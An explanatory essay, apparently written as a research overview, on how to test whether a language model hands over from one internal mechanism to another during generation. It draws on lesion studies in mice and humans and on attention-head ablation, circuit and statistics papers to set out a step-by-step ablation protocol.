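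Silencing the forepaw area is a useful control, because a mouse that was merely distracted by the light should have done worse then too. Silencing had little effect on unrewarded trials, but this result is less useful because the mice rarely licked on those trials anyway (between 1% and 15% of the time in the recording sessions). The researchers also didn't film the mice during silencing, so they couldn't tell whether a mouse that failed to lick had made the wrong decision or couldn't carry out the movement.

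In all these experiments, the columns stand for the time of the damage, and the score always comes from the mouse's one answer per trial, the lick at the end. An area that "matters in the delay" is one whose activity during the delay affects that later lick, which is different from affecting the animal's output at that moment. A language model produces a token at every step, so an experimenter can vary the time of the damage and the time of the measurement separately.

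### Silencing an area before its task begins

Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*, added a baseline window. Each trial began with a flash of light. A second later, on half the trials, a device flicked one whisker, and the mouse had to wait another second for a tone before licking. The researchers silenced 11 areas in nine mice, in four windows: the baseline between the flash and the whisker flick, the flick, the delay and the response. They ran 21,293 trials with the silencing light on.

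Silencing any of the 11 areas around the time of the whisker flick made the mice miss more rewards, with the strongest effect from secondary whisker touch cortex. In the delay, the strongest effects came from silencing anterolateral motor cortex and medial prefrontal cortex. In the response window, silencing the tongue and jaw area of motor cortex, anterolateral motor cortex or secondary whisker motor cortex reduced both correct and incorrect licks. Most of these effects have a p-value of 0.016, the lowest the test can give with nine mice after correcting for four windows. This value occurs only if every mouse did worse, so it reflects how consistent the effect was across mice rather than its size.

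Since every area mattered at the flick, no pair can show a clean handover on either side of it. The study is most useful here because it includes a baseline window. Silencing medial prefrontal cortex had the largest effect of any area in the delay, but it also impaired performance in every other window, including the baseline, before the whisker had moved and there was any plan to lick. Without the baseline, the delay result could have been mistaken for evidence that the area stores that plan. Its neurons also showed no robust sustained activity in the delay. Esmaeili and colleagues suggest that the area may instead represent the rules of the task, or the mouse's strategy or motivation.

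A baseline period must not contain anything the animal uses. This one began with the flash that announced the trial, and silencing visual cortex during it also reduced the rewards the mice earned, perhaps because they missed the flash. Goard and colleagues ran a cleaner version, though only with visual cortex and in one mouse. Silencing the area for the two seconds before the pattern appeared lowered d′ by 0.15, compared with 1.93 during the pattern. The small drop also showed that the slow recovery of some neurons wasn't enough to disrupt the next stage of the trial.

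Even well-timed silencing can't show why an area matters at that time. Esmaeili and colleagues found that silencing several other areas during the delay, including both whisker touch areas, had smaller effects. Trained mice move their jaws and tongues while they wait, and silencing these areas reduced the movements. The researchers think these movements may help a mouse remember its plan. If so, an area could affect memory during the delay without storing anything itself.

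### One area with two roles

The tongue and jaw area in the same study has opposite effects at different times. In trained mice, its activity dips just after the whisker flick. When the researchers used light to excite the area during this dip, the mice licked prematurely more often. The area has to be active in the response window, and silencing it then reduced rewarded licks more than silencing any other area did. Silencing it around the flick or during the delay improved performance by making premature licks rarer. An experimenter who looked only for more premature licks after silencing would therefore have missed that the dip in activity helps the mice.

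The human evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse. The pulse induces a current in the cortex underneath and disrupts its activity. Researchers can vary the delay between showing a picture and delivering the pulse to find when the disruption affects performance.

Pitcher, Goldhaber and colleagues (2012), in *Two Critical and Functionally Distinct Stages of Face and Body Perception*, used it on two areas of the right hemisphere, one that responds most to faces and one that responds most to bodies. Volunteers saw a picture and then had to match it to another. Pulses at up to 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared did harm in two separate periods, and the type of harm changed between them:

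| Area stimulated | Worse after pulses at 40/50 ms | Worse after pulses at 100/110 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Face area | faces and bodies | faces only |
| Body area | faces and bodies | bodies only |

The two areas show a double dissociation in the later period but not in the earlier one. The researchers interpret the early period as a "presumably" preparatory stage that handles any kind of picture, and the later period as a stage specialised for one category. The experiment shows that the task depended on the same area in two different ways, but it doesn't establish what either area is doing at 40 milliseconds.

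If the volunteers had seen only faces, the face area would have mattered in both periods and the experiment would not have revealed the change. Similarly, a set of attention heads may matter both before and after a candidate step even though the model has changed how it uses them, and a single score for harm would not detect this.

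## Have ablations separated two mechanisms inside a language model?

A test for a handover needs two mechanisms, A and B, that an experimenter can disable separately. If ablating A always damaged B's work too, it would be pointless to ask when each one matters. So the experimenter first has to show an ordinary double dissociation between two tasks, without reference to time. Research on how models copy text provides a good example.

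### Finding two kinds of copying head

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy a whole word at once, even if it takes up several tokens. The paper's title comes from the dual-route model of reading.

The two kinds of head are hard to tell apart because both help a model copy a word like "waxwing". To separate them, Feucht and colleagues used the fact that such words are several tokens long (here "w", "ax" and "wing"). Just before the model writes "w", a head that copies single tokens can only help with "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

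To measure this, they gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a name, and then the same random tokens again, so that the name should come next. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced the first half with unrelated tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then ran the second version but inserted one head's output from the first, at the last random token before the name. The head's concept score is the resulting gain for the second token of the name:

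concept score = p(second token, with the head's output inserted) − p(second token, without it)

They averaged this over 1,024 names. The token score is calculated the same way, except that random tokens replace the name and the gain is measured for the first random token.

The two scores identified largely different heads. In all four models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B), the scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the model was about to copy a word, the token heads mostly attended to the word's first token, while the concept heads mostly attended to its last token, where models usually store the meaning of the whole word. A few heads did both.

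### Ablating each kind

Each prompt in the ablation tests gave ten numbered words and then a second list with a counterpart for each word, such as its English translation or its antonym. The second list stopped just before the tenth item, and the model had to predict that item's first token. In two of the tasks, the second list repeated the first, which contained either English words or random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts.

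Feucht and colleagues ablated the top k heads in one ranking or the other. They replaced each head's output, at every position in the prompt, with its average over 1,024 unrelated documents. In Llama 2 7B, the results were roughly as follows:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy falls |
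| Copying English words | little change | little change |

This is a double dissociation between copying nonsense and the tasks that depend on meaning. It is also a crossover, so it can't be explained just by the token heads being more important overall.

Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads on a separate test before ablating them, so they didn't search for a pair of lesions that happened to give this pattern. One result was still nearly guaranteed, because they picked the token heads for copying random tokens and then found that the model couldn't copy random tokens without them. The effect of the concept heads on translation is more of a discovery, because the score used to pick those heads doesn't involve a second language.

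If English copying survives because either route is enough, ablating both sets together should make it fail, which the separate ablations don't test.

The ablated models paraphrased when Feucht and colleagues let them write freely. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B dropped "not without pleasure" from a literary sentence and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

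English copying looks less reliable in some of the free writing than in the accuracy scores. When Llama 2 7B had to repeat a list of English words with the same 32 heads ablated, it instead wrote sentences containing some of the words. OLMo and Pythia copied none of them. The scored task was much easier because the prompt already contained nine correct copies and the model had to produce only one more token. These are single examples, but they suggest that how damaging an ablation looks can depend on how much of the text the model has to write itself.

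The dissociation also varies between models. In OLMo, ablating concept heads somewhat impaired nonsense copying. In Pythia, ablating token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying, so only the concept heads had a selective effect. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of induction may not have fully separated. Even in Llama 2 7B, the separation was weaker for words that are only one token long, where copying a token and copying a word are nearly the same.

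### Two roles that ablation can't separate

Ablating function-vector heads, which encode the task, damages translation much as ablating concept heads does. The two sets of heads might look like parts of one mechanism if we measured only translation accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues separated concept heads from function-vector heads by moving their outputs between prompts. They took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child" and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. Llama 2 7B then wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they instead moved the function-vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the correct word, but into English instead of Russian. It therefore seems that the concept heads carry the word's meaning and the function-vector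 heads carry the choice of output language. The language switch didn't work for every pair of prompts, though. Moving the function-vector heads' outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one failed to switch the output to Italian.

Translation accuracy couldn't show the difference because an answer is wrong if either its meaning or its language is wrong. Ablation might have separated the two sets if answers with the right meaning had been counted as correct in any language. A test for a handover between them would have the same problem, because a score that depends on both mechanisms at every step can't show a switch from one to the other.

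### Grammar and reasoning

Copying is a narrow skill, but Kyle Mahowald and colleagues have proposed a much broader division, between formal competence (getting grammar and word forms right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation). There is considerable, though disputed, evidence that different regions of the human brain handle the two. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might reason better with a similar separation.

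Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a dissociation between the two kinds of mechanism in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and five functional tasks, such as working out which of two people received a bottle of water.

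For each task they searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of connections between components that is enough to do the task. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the model on the prompt but replaced everything that passed through the other connections with activations from a contrasting prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are". The result is a number called faithfulness:

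faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything replaced) ÷ (score of the intact model − score with everything replaced)

Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's importance from gradients. They then kept only as many of the most important connections as they needed to reach a faithfulness of 85%. On average, the resulting circuit for verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects used 3%.

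They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks to see how much of the model's performance it recovered:

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

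The overlap figures don't support a division between formal and functional mechanisms. Formal circuits share little with functional ones, but they share almost as little with each other, so there is no single grammar mechanism to ablate. The faithfulness figures support the division better, because a circuit does better on tasks of its own kind. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The division was clearer in circuits built from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

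Even so, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) suggest that formal tasks draw on a shared pool of mechanisms, and that not every task strictly needs all of them.

Neither measure amounts to a double dissociation, which would have required removing the circuit for a formal task, checking that a functional task survived, and then doing the reverse. Low overlap makes this outcome more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because two circuits could depend on the same few critical connections. Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, so removing one whole circuit would probably damage every task.

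### How much damage is enough?

A lesion can be too small to reveal anything. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a small recurrent network to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of speech sounds. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformer, and this one was not a language model. It learned all the words and could also repeat 97.25% of the invented words in a test set. Studies of patients suggest that people have separate routes for real and invented words, so the researchers removed single units to see whether the network had developed separate routes too.

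If the network used two routes, some damaged copies should have been worse at real words and others at invented ones. Instead, all 128 copies did about equally badly on both, or somewhat worse on invented words. Dager and colleagues call this a single dissociation or possibly none. The intact network already made more mistakes on invented words, so the small difference could mean only that invented words are harder.

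They also caution that this doesn't rule out two routes. Removing one unit may barely affect a route that is spread over many. In Llama 2 7B, the paraphrasing appeared only after Feucht and colleagues ablated dozens of heads chosen for their function.

Without one of its units, the word-repetition network got up to 80% of words wrong, both real and invented, because it stopped before reaching the end. The errors therefore fell mainly on the later sounds of a word, although the unit was missing throughout. The unit may have mattered from the start, for instance by helping to track how much of the word was left. Even so, a plot of the errors by position could have looked like half of a handover, with the unit becoming necessary partway through.

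Too much damage causes a different problem. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed either the direction or the length of the internal vectors in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. They did this at every position in eight of the middle layers and varied the strength of the damage.

For a fair comparison, both changes had to move the vector by the same distance, d. If the vector has length L, they could do this by multiplying it by 1 + d/L or 1 − d/L, or by rotating it through an angle θ, where

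cos θ = 1 − d² ÷ (2L²)

The vectors in these layers typically had lengths of 15 to 25. A strength of 5 would change the length of a vector of length 20 by a quarter or turn it by about 14 degrees.

They measured the effect on prediction loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, using ordinary sentences. They also measured how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". The undamaged model did so 89.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows the rise in loss and the fall in agreement accuracy, in percentage points:

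| Strength | Loss, length changed | Loss, direction changed | Agreement, length changed | Agreement, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.70 | +3.76 | −20.4 | −1.6 |
| 10 | +3.26 | +7.06 | −33.5 | −12.4 |
| 15 | +4.60 | +7.72 | −36.0 | −22.1 |

At every strength, changing the direction harms prediction more than changing the length does, while changing the length harms agreement more. The size of the change alone can't explain this crossover, even though the two changes don't stay matched in size. At strength 5, the rotated vectors had moved about three times as far from their original values as the rescaled ones by the final layer. That might explain why rotation harms prediction more, but it makes rotation's smaller effect on agreement more surprising.

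The near-zero effect is much less stable across strengths than the crossover. At strength 5, changing the direction seems to barely affect agreement. At strength 15, it lowers agreement by 22.1 points, more than changing the length did at strength 5. As strength increases, the ratio of the length effect to the direction effect on agreement falls from 12.8 to 2.7 and then to 1.6.

The gap in percentage points instead rises from 18.8 to 21.1 and then falls to 13.9. Part of this fall is a floor effect. At strength 15, changing the length leaves accuracy at 53.5%, so it can't drop much further, while the effect of changing the direction can still grow.

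Weaker damage might have given a cleaner result, but Vardhan and Teja report agreement only from strength 5 upwards. At that strength, changing the length raises the loss by 0.70, which is equivalent to halving the probability of each correct token. So none of these strengths gives the strict pattern that a temporal double dissociation requires. Testing at a single strength could easily give a misleading answer about whether a model shows one.

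The strength of an attention-head ablation depends partly on how many heads are ablated. Feucht and colleagues varied this number and found that, in Llama 2 7B, the gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when they ablated about 80 concept heads.

Vardhan and Teja's result also shows that a double dissociation can occur without two separate mechanisms. Direction and length are properties of the same vectors, so a model can't switch from one set of components for direction to another for length. The pattern was also reversed in TinyLlama, which rescales its vectors differently from Pythia. In TinyLlama, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as changes in direction.

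### From tasks to steps

The heads in Llama 2 7B are the best candidates here for a temporal test, because disabling each set selectively harms a different kind of task. But the list experiments scored only one token per prompt, so they can't show whether the model ever switches from one set to the other within a text. The ablation also covered every position, so the harm could have arisen while the model was reading the first list or while it was predicting the missing item.

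Each prompt also required the same kind of copying throughout. Llama 2 7B might use its token heads for a whole list of nonsense and its concept heads for a whole translation, without switching partway through either. For ordinary English, Feucht and colleagues think the two routes work in parallel, which would be a mixture rather than a handover. A handover seems more likely in a text that moves from material only the token heads can copy, such as a string of nonsense, to material that requires the concept heads, such as a translation.

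## How is the test run on a language model?

Suppose a prompt asks Llama 2 7B to copy a string of random tokens and then translate a list of French words. With the token heads as A and the concept heads as B, an experimenter could test for a handover in six steps:

1. Name A and B. Choose the heads on separate prompts, and check that ablating each set harms its own task and spares the other's.
2. Fix the candidate step by a criterion that doesn't depend on the ablations. Here it is the first token of the translation.
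3. Align the prompts on that step, however much text comes before it.
4. Ablate A in the window before the candidate step and, in a separate run, in the window after it. Do the same with B.
5. Score every step on a fixed prefix, meaning the same preceding text in every run.
6. Repeat the ablations with control heads.

Two sets of heads can overlap by accident, so step 1 should include a comparison of their overlap with chance. The number of shared heads expected by chance is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the number of heads in the model. Two random sets of 32 from Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads would share one on average. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to pairs of head sets named after Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, two different language disorders. Excluding heads that tied in the rankings, the pairs still shared 383 heads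 in total, compared with 156 expected by chance. An experimenter who finds that much overlap could drop the shared heads from both sets.

### Choosing the step and lining up the prompts

The text often makes the candidate step obvious, as with a closing quotation mark or the start of a translation. If it doesn't, the intact model's behaviour may reveal one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracks how the distribution of possible outcomes changes from token to token, and uses a Bayesian change-point model to test for an abrupt change and estimate where it happened. An abrupt change in outcomes gives the experimenter a definite step to test, though it doesn't show that the mechanism changed. Choosing the step where the ablation effects cross would be circular, because noisy curves often cross somewhere.

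Aligning the outputs matters because the tenth generated token might belong to the copied string for one prompt and to the translation for another. Averaging over the tenth token of every output would then make a sharp handover look gradual.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) handles prompts of different lengths with schemas, which label spans of text by their role. In one example, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject, although they have different lengths. A schema for the handover test could label the copied string and the translation. The paper adds up the scores within a span, but an average would suit this test better, because a sum would make a model seem to need A more for a long string than for a short one.

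### Ablating one window at a time

Many automatic methods for finding circuits give each connection between components a single score, summed over all positions. A connection that helps by 100 at one position and hurts by 100 at another therefore scores zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by their importance for working out who received an object, once with this cancellation and once without it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different parts of the data. A head that helped before the candidate step and interfered after it could look unimportant for the same reason.

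The pass that processes one token predicts the next, so a window is easy to misplace by one token. In the club motto example, the model predicts "vote" while it processes "herons". It predicts the first word after the quotation while it processes the closing quotation mark, so the "after" window has to start at that mark.

Attention reads only the current and earlier positions, so ablating a head after the candidate step can't affect the output before that step. Ablating a head before the step can affect the output both before and after it, because later steps read the cached keys and values from earlier ones. To keep this carry-over out of the four cells, the experimenter should ablate and score in the same window.

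The two windows can also be separated. *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025), a study of how to make models faster, skipped part of the attention computation at tokens 512 to 1,024 of each of 1,024 Wikipedia articles, then measured how well the model predicted later tokens of the same articles.

### What replaces the head's output

Zero, mean and resampling ablation differ in what they leave of a head's output, which we can write as

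output = μ + δ

where μ is the head's average over a set of reference texts and δ is how far its output on this text departs from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both μ and δ, while mean ablation removes only δ. After resampling, the rest of the model receives μ plus the δ of a different text.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Later layers may have adapted to a constant μ, so removing it could disrupt them even if δ doesn't matter.

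In Google's Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean lead to different conclusions about which head drives a feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing head 6 cut it by 12%, which suggests that head 3 drives it. But replacing the outputs with their means raised the activity by 7% for head 3 and 1% for head 6, so by this method neither head drives it. For another feature, either method reduced activity by about 30% when applied to head 6. These results come from one layer of one model, so they don't show how often the choice of method matters.

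A constant of this kind could hide the pattern in a test for a handover. If later layers always depend on A's μ, zeroing A will do harm both before and after the candidate step, even if the model stops using A for copying.

Zeroing and mean ablation often give similar results, though. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on individual units that matter for grammar. The correlation between the resulting losses was at least 0.988 in most of the models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations close to zero, so both methods replaced the units' output with nearly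 the same value. In GPT-2, the averages were often well away from zero.

How closely ablation methods agree also depends on how much of the model the experimenter replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a chosen set of components gave results within seven points of each other under zero, mean and resampling ablation. Keeping only that set and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. The handover test removes small sets, so the choice of method should matter less, but it would still be worth using two.

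Mean ablation also requires choosing which positions to average over. A head's typical output may differ between copying and translating, so I expect a separate mean for each window to work better than one for the whole text.

### Scoring each step

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that almost all research on model internals uses tasks with a single output token, and proposes two ways of scoring longer outputs. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. At a single step it is

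divergence = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × [log p(v) − log p without X (v)]

The part in square brackets is the ablation effect for token v, so the divergence is the average ablation effect over every token the intact model might have written, with each token weighted by its probability. In the motto example, ablating A cut the probability of "vote" from 0.90 to 0.03, an effect of 3.40. If we treat all other tokens as one, their probability rose from 0.10 to 0.97, an effect of −2.27, and the divergence is 0.90 × 3.40 − 0.10 × 2.27, or about 2.83. Unlike the ablation effect, the divergence is never negative, so it can't show that an ablation improved a prediction.

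Sun's next-token score uses a fixed prefix. It adds up the divergence at each step, computed after the correct preceding tokens, and the separate terms show where the harm occurs. The joint-token score compares the probabilities of whole sequences. For two tokens, it equals the divergence at the first step plus the divergence at the second, averaged over first tokens sampled from the intact model. This score captures dependencies between tokens better, but Sun notes that it is hard to compute for long outputs.

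Next-token scoring suits the handover test better than joint scoring because it gives a number for every step. The joint score also averages over different continuations, where the candidate step may come at different places or not at all.

Accuracy is a risky substitute for either score. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave models a sentence about something that lasted from one year to another and had them complete the second year. In OLMo 1B, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the gap between the model's raw scores for valid and invalid years, initially about 5, shrank by 1.98. The model still usually chose a valid year, but by a smaller margin. Someone who measured only accuracy would record this as one of the "no effect" cells.

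### Comparing with random heads

Removing almost any heads from a sensitive part of a model can do damage, so a matched random control ablates the same number of unselected heads, drawn at random from the same layers.

Xu ran this control on several tasks in three models. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, which OLMo 1B did correctly 80.5% of the time. Ablating five heads with the expected attention pattern lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, to zero, but ablating five random heads from the same layer also lowered it by 40.7 points. All of the selected heads were in the first layer, which does the early processing of the input.

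That control was a single random draw. Over ten draws, the average loss was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The loss from the selected heads was therefore 23 points larger than the random average, which is only about 1.3 standard deviations. The comparison may understate the difference between selected and random heads, since accuracy can't fall below zero. The result was much clearer for Pythia 1B on the task with years, where five selected heads produced a loss of 69 points and ten random draws produced essentially none.

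The experimenter needs these controls in both windows, because random damage disrupts some tasks more than others. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random heads lowered scores by about 6 points on school maths problems, though with a standard deviation nearly as large, and by only 0.2 points on a test of general knowledge. The task usually changes at the candidate step, so the effect of random damage may change there too. Suppose the effect of ablating A falls from 1.0 before the step to 0.2 after it. This matches half of the pattern expected from a handover, but if the effect of ablating random heads falls from 0.9 to 0.2, nearly all of the change comes from the text becoming harder to disrupt.

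### Restoring a head in one window

Another way to find out when a head matters is to ablate it everywhere and then put its original output back at some positions. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He zeroed heads at all positions and then restored them either throughout the prompt or throughout the answer. The result is a recovery fraction:

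recovery = (damage from ablating everywhere − damage left after restoring) ÷ damage from ablating everywhere

A value of 1 means that restoring the head in that window repaired all the damage, and 0 means that it repaired none. A negative value means that it made things worse. The damage here is the fall in the log probability of the correct answer:

| Model and task | Restored | Damage | Recovery, prompt | Recovery, answer |
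|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | one head in layer 23 | 0.259 | 0.022 | 1.000 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | one head in layer 0 | 0.118 | 1.003 | −0.019 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | set of five heads | 0.545 | 0.356 | 0.820 |
| Qwen, clock times | set of five heads | 1.875 | 0.722 | 0.478 |

The first two heads have almost opposite timing. The Qwen head matters while the model produces the answer, and the Llama head matters while the model reads the prompt. They don't form a double dissociation, because they come from different models and tasks. Each task also had only 25 prompts.

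The two fractions in a row needn't add up to 1. For the last set they add up to 1.2, which can happen if restoring either window repairs some of the same damage. A set can also mix heads that matter at different times. The Llama set of five includes the prompt head in the second row, two heads that matter during the answer, and one with a mixed profile. Such a set would make a poor "mechanism A", because different heads would produce its effect in each window.

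In a handover test, the experimenter could restore A in three windows: the prompt, the output before the candidate step, and the output after it. This would help catch a case in which A computes its result and stores it in the cache while the model reads the prompt. Ablating A only during generation would miss this case.

### The interaction contrast

The four ablation effects can be combined into a single number, the interaction contrast:

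contrast = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after)

It measures how much more A's effect falls across the candidate step than B's does. Here are three invented cases:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Case 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Case 3 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.6 |

Case 1 has the full pattern, with a contrast of 2.9 − (−2.7) = 5.6. In case 2 the contrast is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, which would be statistically significant with enough prompts, but ablating A still has a large effect after the step and B's effect doesn't change. Case 3 has the same contrast as case 1, although ablating A does more harm than ablating B both before and after the step. The contrast can therefore show that the two mechanisms have different time courses, but showing a temporal double dissociation requires the four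 separate effects.

The contrast is still useful because it removes some differences that are common to every ablation. If every ablation did 0.5 more harm before the step, both "before" effects would rise by 0.5 and the contrast would stay the same. This works only if the extra harm is additive, so the result depends on the choice of scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares how ablations damage a model's comprehension and production, reports withdrawing an index partly because of a similar problem.

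### Showing that an effect is absent

A double dissociation requires that two of the four cells show no effect, and a non-significant result isn't enough to establish that. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The researcher must decide how large that is before seeing the data.

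Suppose the experimenter decides that effects between −0.2 and 0.2 are negligible. An effect of 0.2 cuts a token's probability by about 18%. Two invented experiments then both estimate A's effect after the candidate step at 0.10:

| | 16 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval | −0.29 to 0.49 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 90% interval | −0.23 to 0.43 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
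| Significantly different from zero? | no | yes |
| Shown to be negligible? | no | yes |

The small experiment can't rule out an effect of 0.43, which would cut the probability by 35%. The large one finds an effect that is probably real but too small to matter. A non-significant result therefore shouldn't count as "no effect". If it did, the small experiment would support a handover and the large one would count against it. The equivalence test uses the 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and both have to succeed.

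*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. The researchers therefore report the smallest margin their data could support. For a positive effect, this is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.17 in the larger experiment above. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin calculated this way shows only which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are negligible, and that the result is inconclusive if the margin is wide.

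The two "harm" cells need the opposite test, which checks whether the effect is larger than the negligible range. All four tests have to succeed, so the experiment needs more data than any single test would. If the tests were independent and each had a 90% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only 66% of the time.

### Counting prompts instead of tokens

These intervals are too narrow if the experimenter treats every token as a separate observation. Tokens from the same prompt share its topic, its difficulty and any quirks of its wording, so their ablation effects tend to be similar. With 50 prompts and 20 scored tokens in each, there are 1,000 scores. If scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction divides this number by

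1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

That leaves the equivalent of about 149 independent scores, and the true standard error is about 2.6 times the naive one. The problem can be much worse, as in one part of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), where treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

A cluster bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole prompts. The experimenter draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the tokens from each. They calculate the four effects and the contrast, then repeat the procedure many times. The middle 90% of the results is the interval used in the equivalence tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical version, which resamples within each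 cluster as well and tends to give wider intervals.

Each draw should use the same prompts for the intact and ablated models, as in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Otherwise, differences in difficulty between prompts would add noise to the comparison. Running the same prompt again doesn't add an independent observation. The intervals in that study apply only to the heads already selected, because the researchers didn't repeat the selection in each draw.

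Prompts that share a template may not be independent. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) therefore resamples templates first and then the items within them. But its main experiments had only three groups of templates, so it also reports intervals that ignore the grouping. In a handover test, 400 prompts built from three templates would give precise results for those templates but little evidence about others.

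## Why can damage before the step harm output after it?

A language model responds at every step, whereas a mouse may lick only once, at the end of a trial. Each of the model's responses becomes part of the input to the next step. An ablation that changes one word of a quotation therefore changes the input to every later step, even if the model no longer uses the ablated heads by then.

Ablating A before the step can harm later output through the written text or through the cache, which can differ even if the words are the same. Either route can make a real handover look like a mixture, because the harm can continue after the model has stopped using A.

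### Isolating each route

An edit made after the last layer can affect later steps only by changing the text, because the model has already stored all the keys and values for that position. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, made such an edit in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used factual questions where the model ranked a wrong word or number highest as the first token of its answer. At the first generation step only, they shifted the final vector so that its component along the correct token's direction matched the median for the model's successful answers.

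Depending on the model, this produced the correct first token in 82.7–92.5% of the failures, but a correct full answer in only 30.5–38.0%. A first token can begin several names, so a model that has just written "Robert" may still choose the wrong surname. One-token answers also count as correct without any carry-over, so the full-answer figures overstate how often the new token changed the rest of the answer.

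Ruscio and Thompson combined the edit with a rule that the first token had to contain a letter or digit. Five further models correctly answered 1.5–5.0% of the failed questions with the rule alone and 20.7–37.1% with both.

Isolating the cache route instead requires changing the stored keys and values while keeping the text the same. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found such a case when they asked Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. The model normally answered 17. They raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 during the pass just before the answer, then removed the edit. The model still wrote "1" first, but then wrote "5" instead of "7".

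Both runs had the same text before the second digit, so the difference had to come from the cache. The edit could have changed only the keys and values in layers 30 to 35, at a single position. Swapping those entries between the two runs also swapped their answers.

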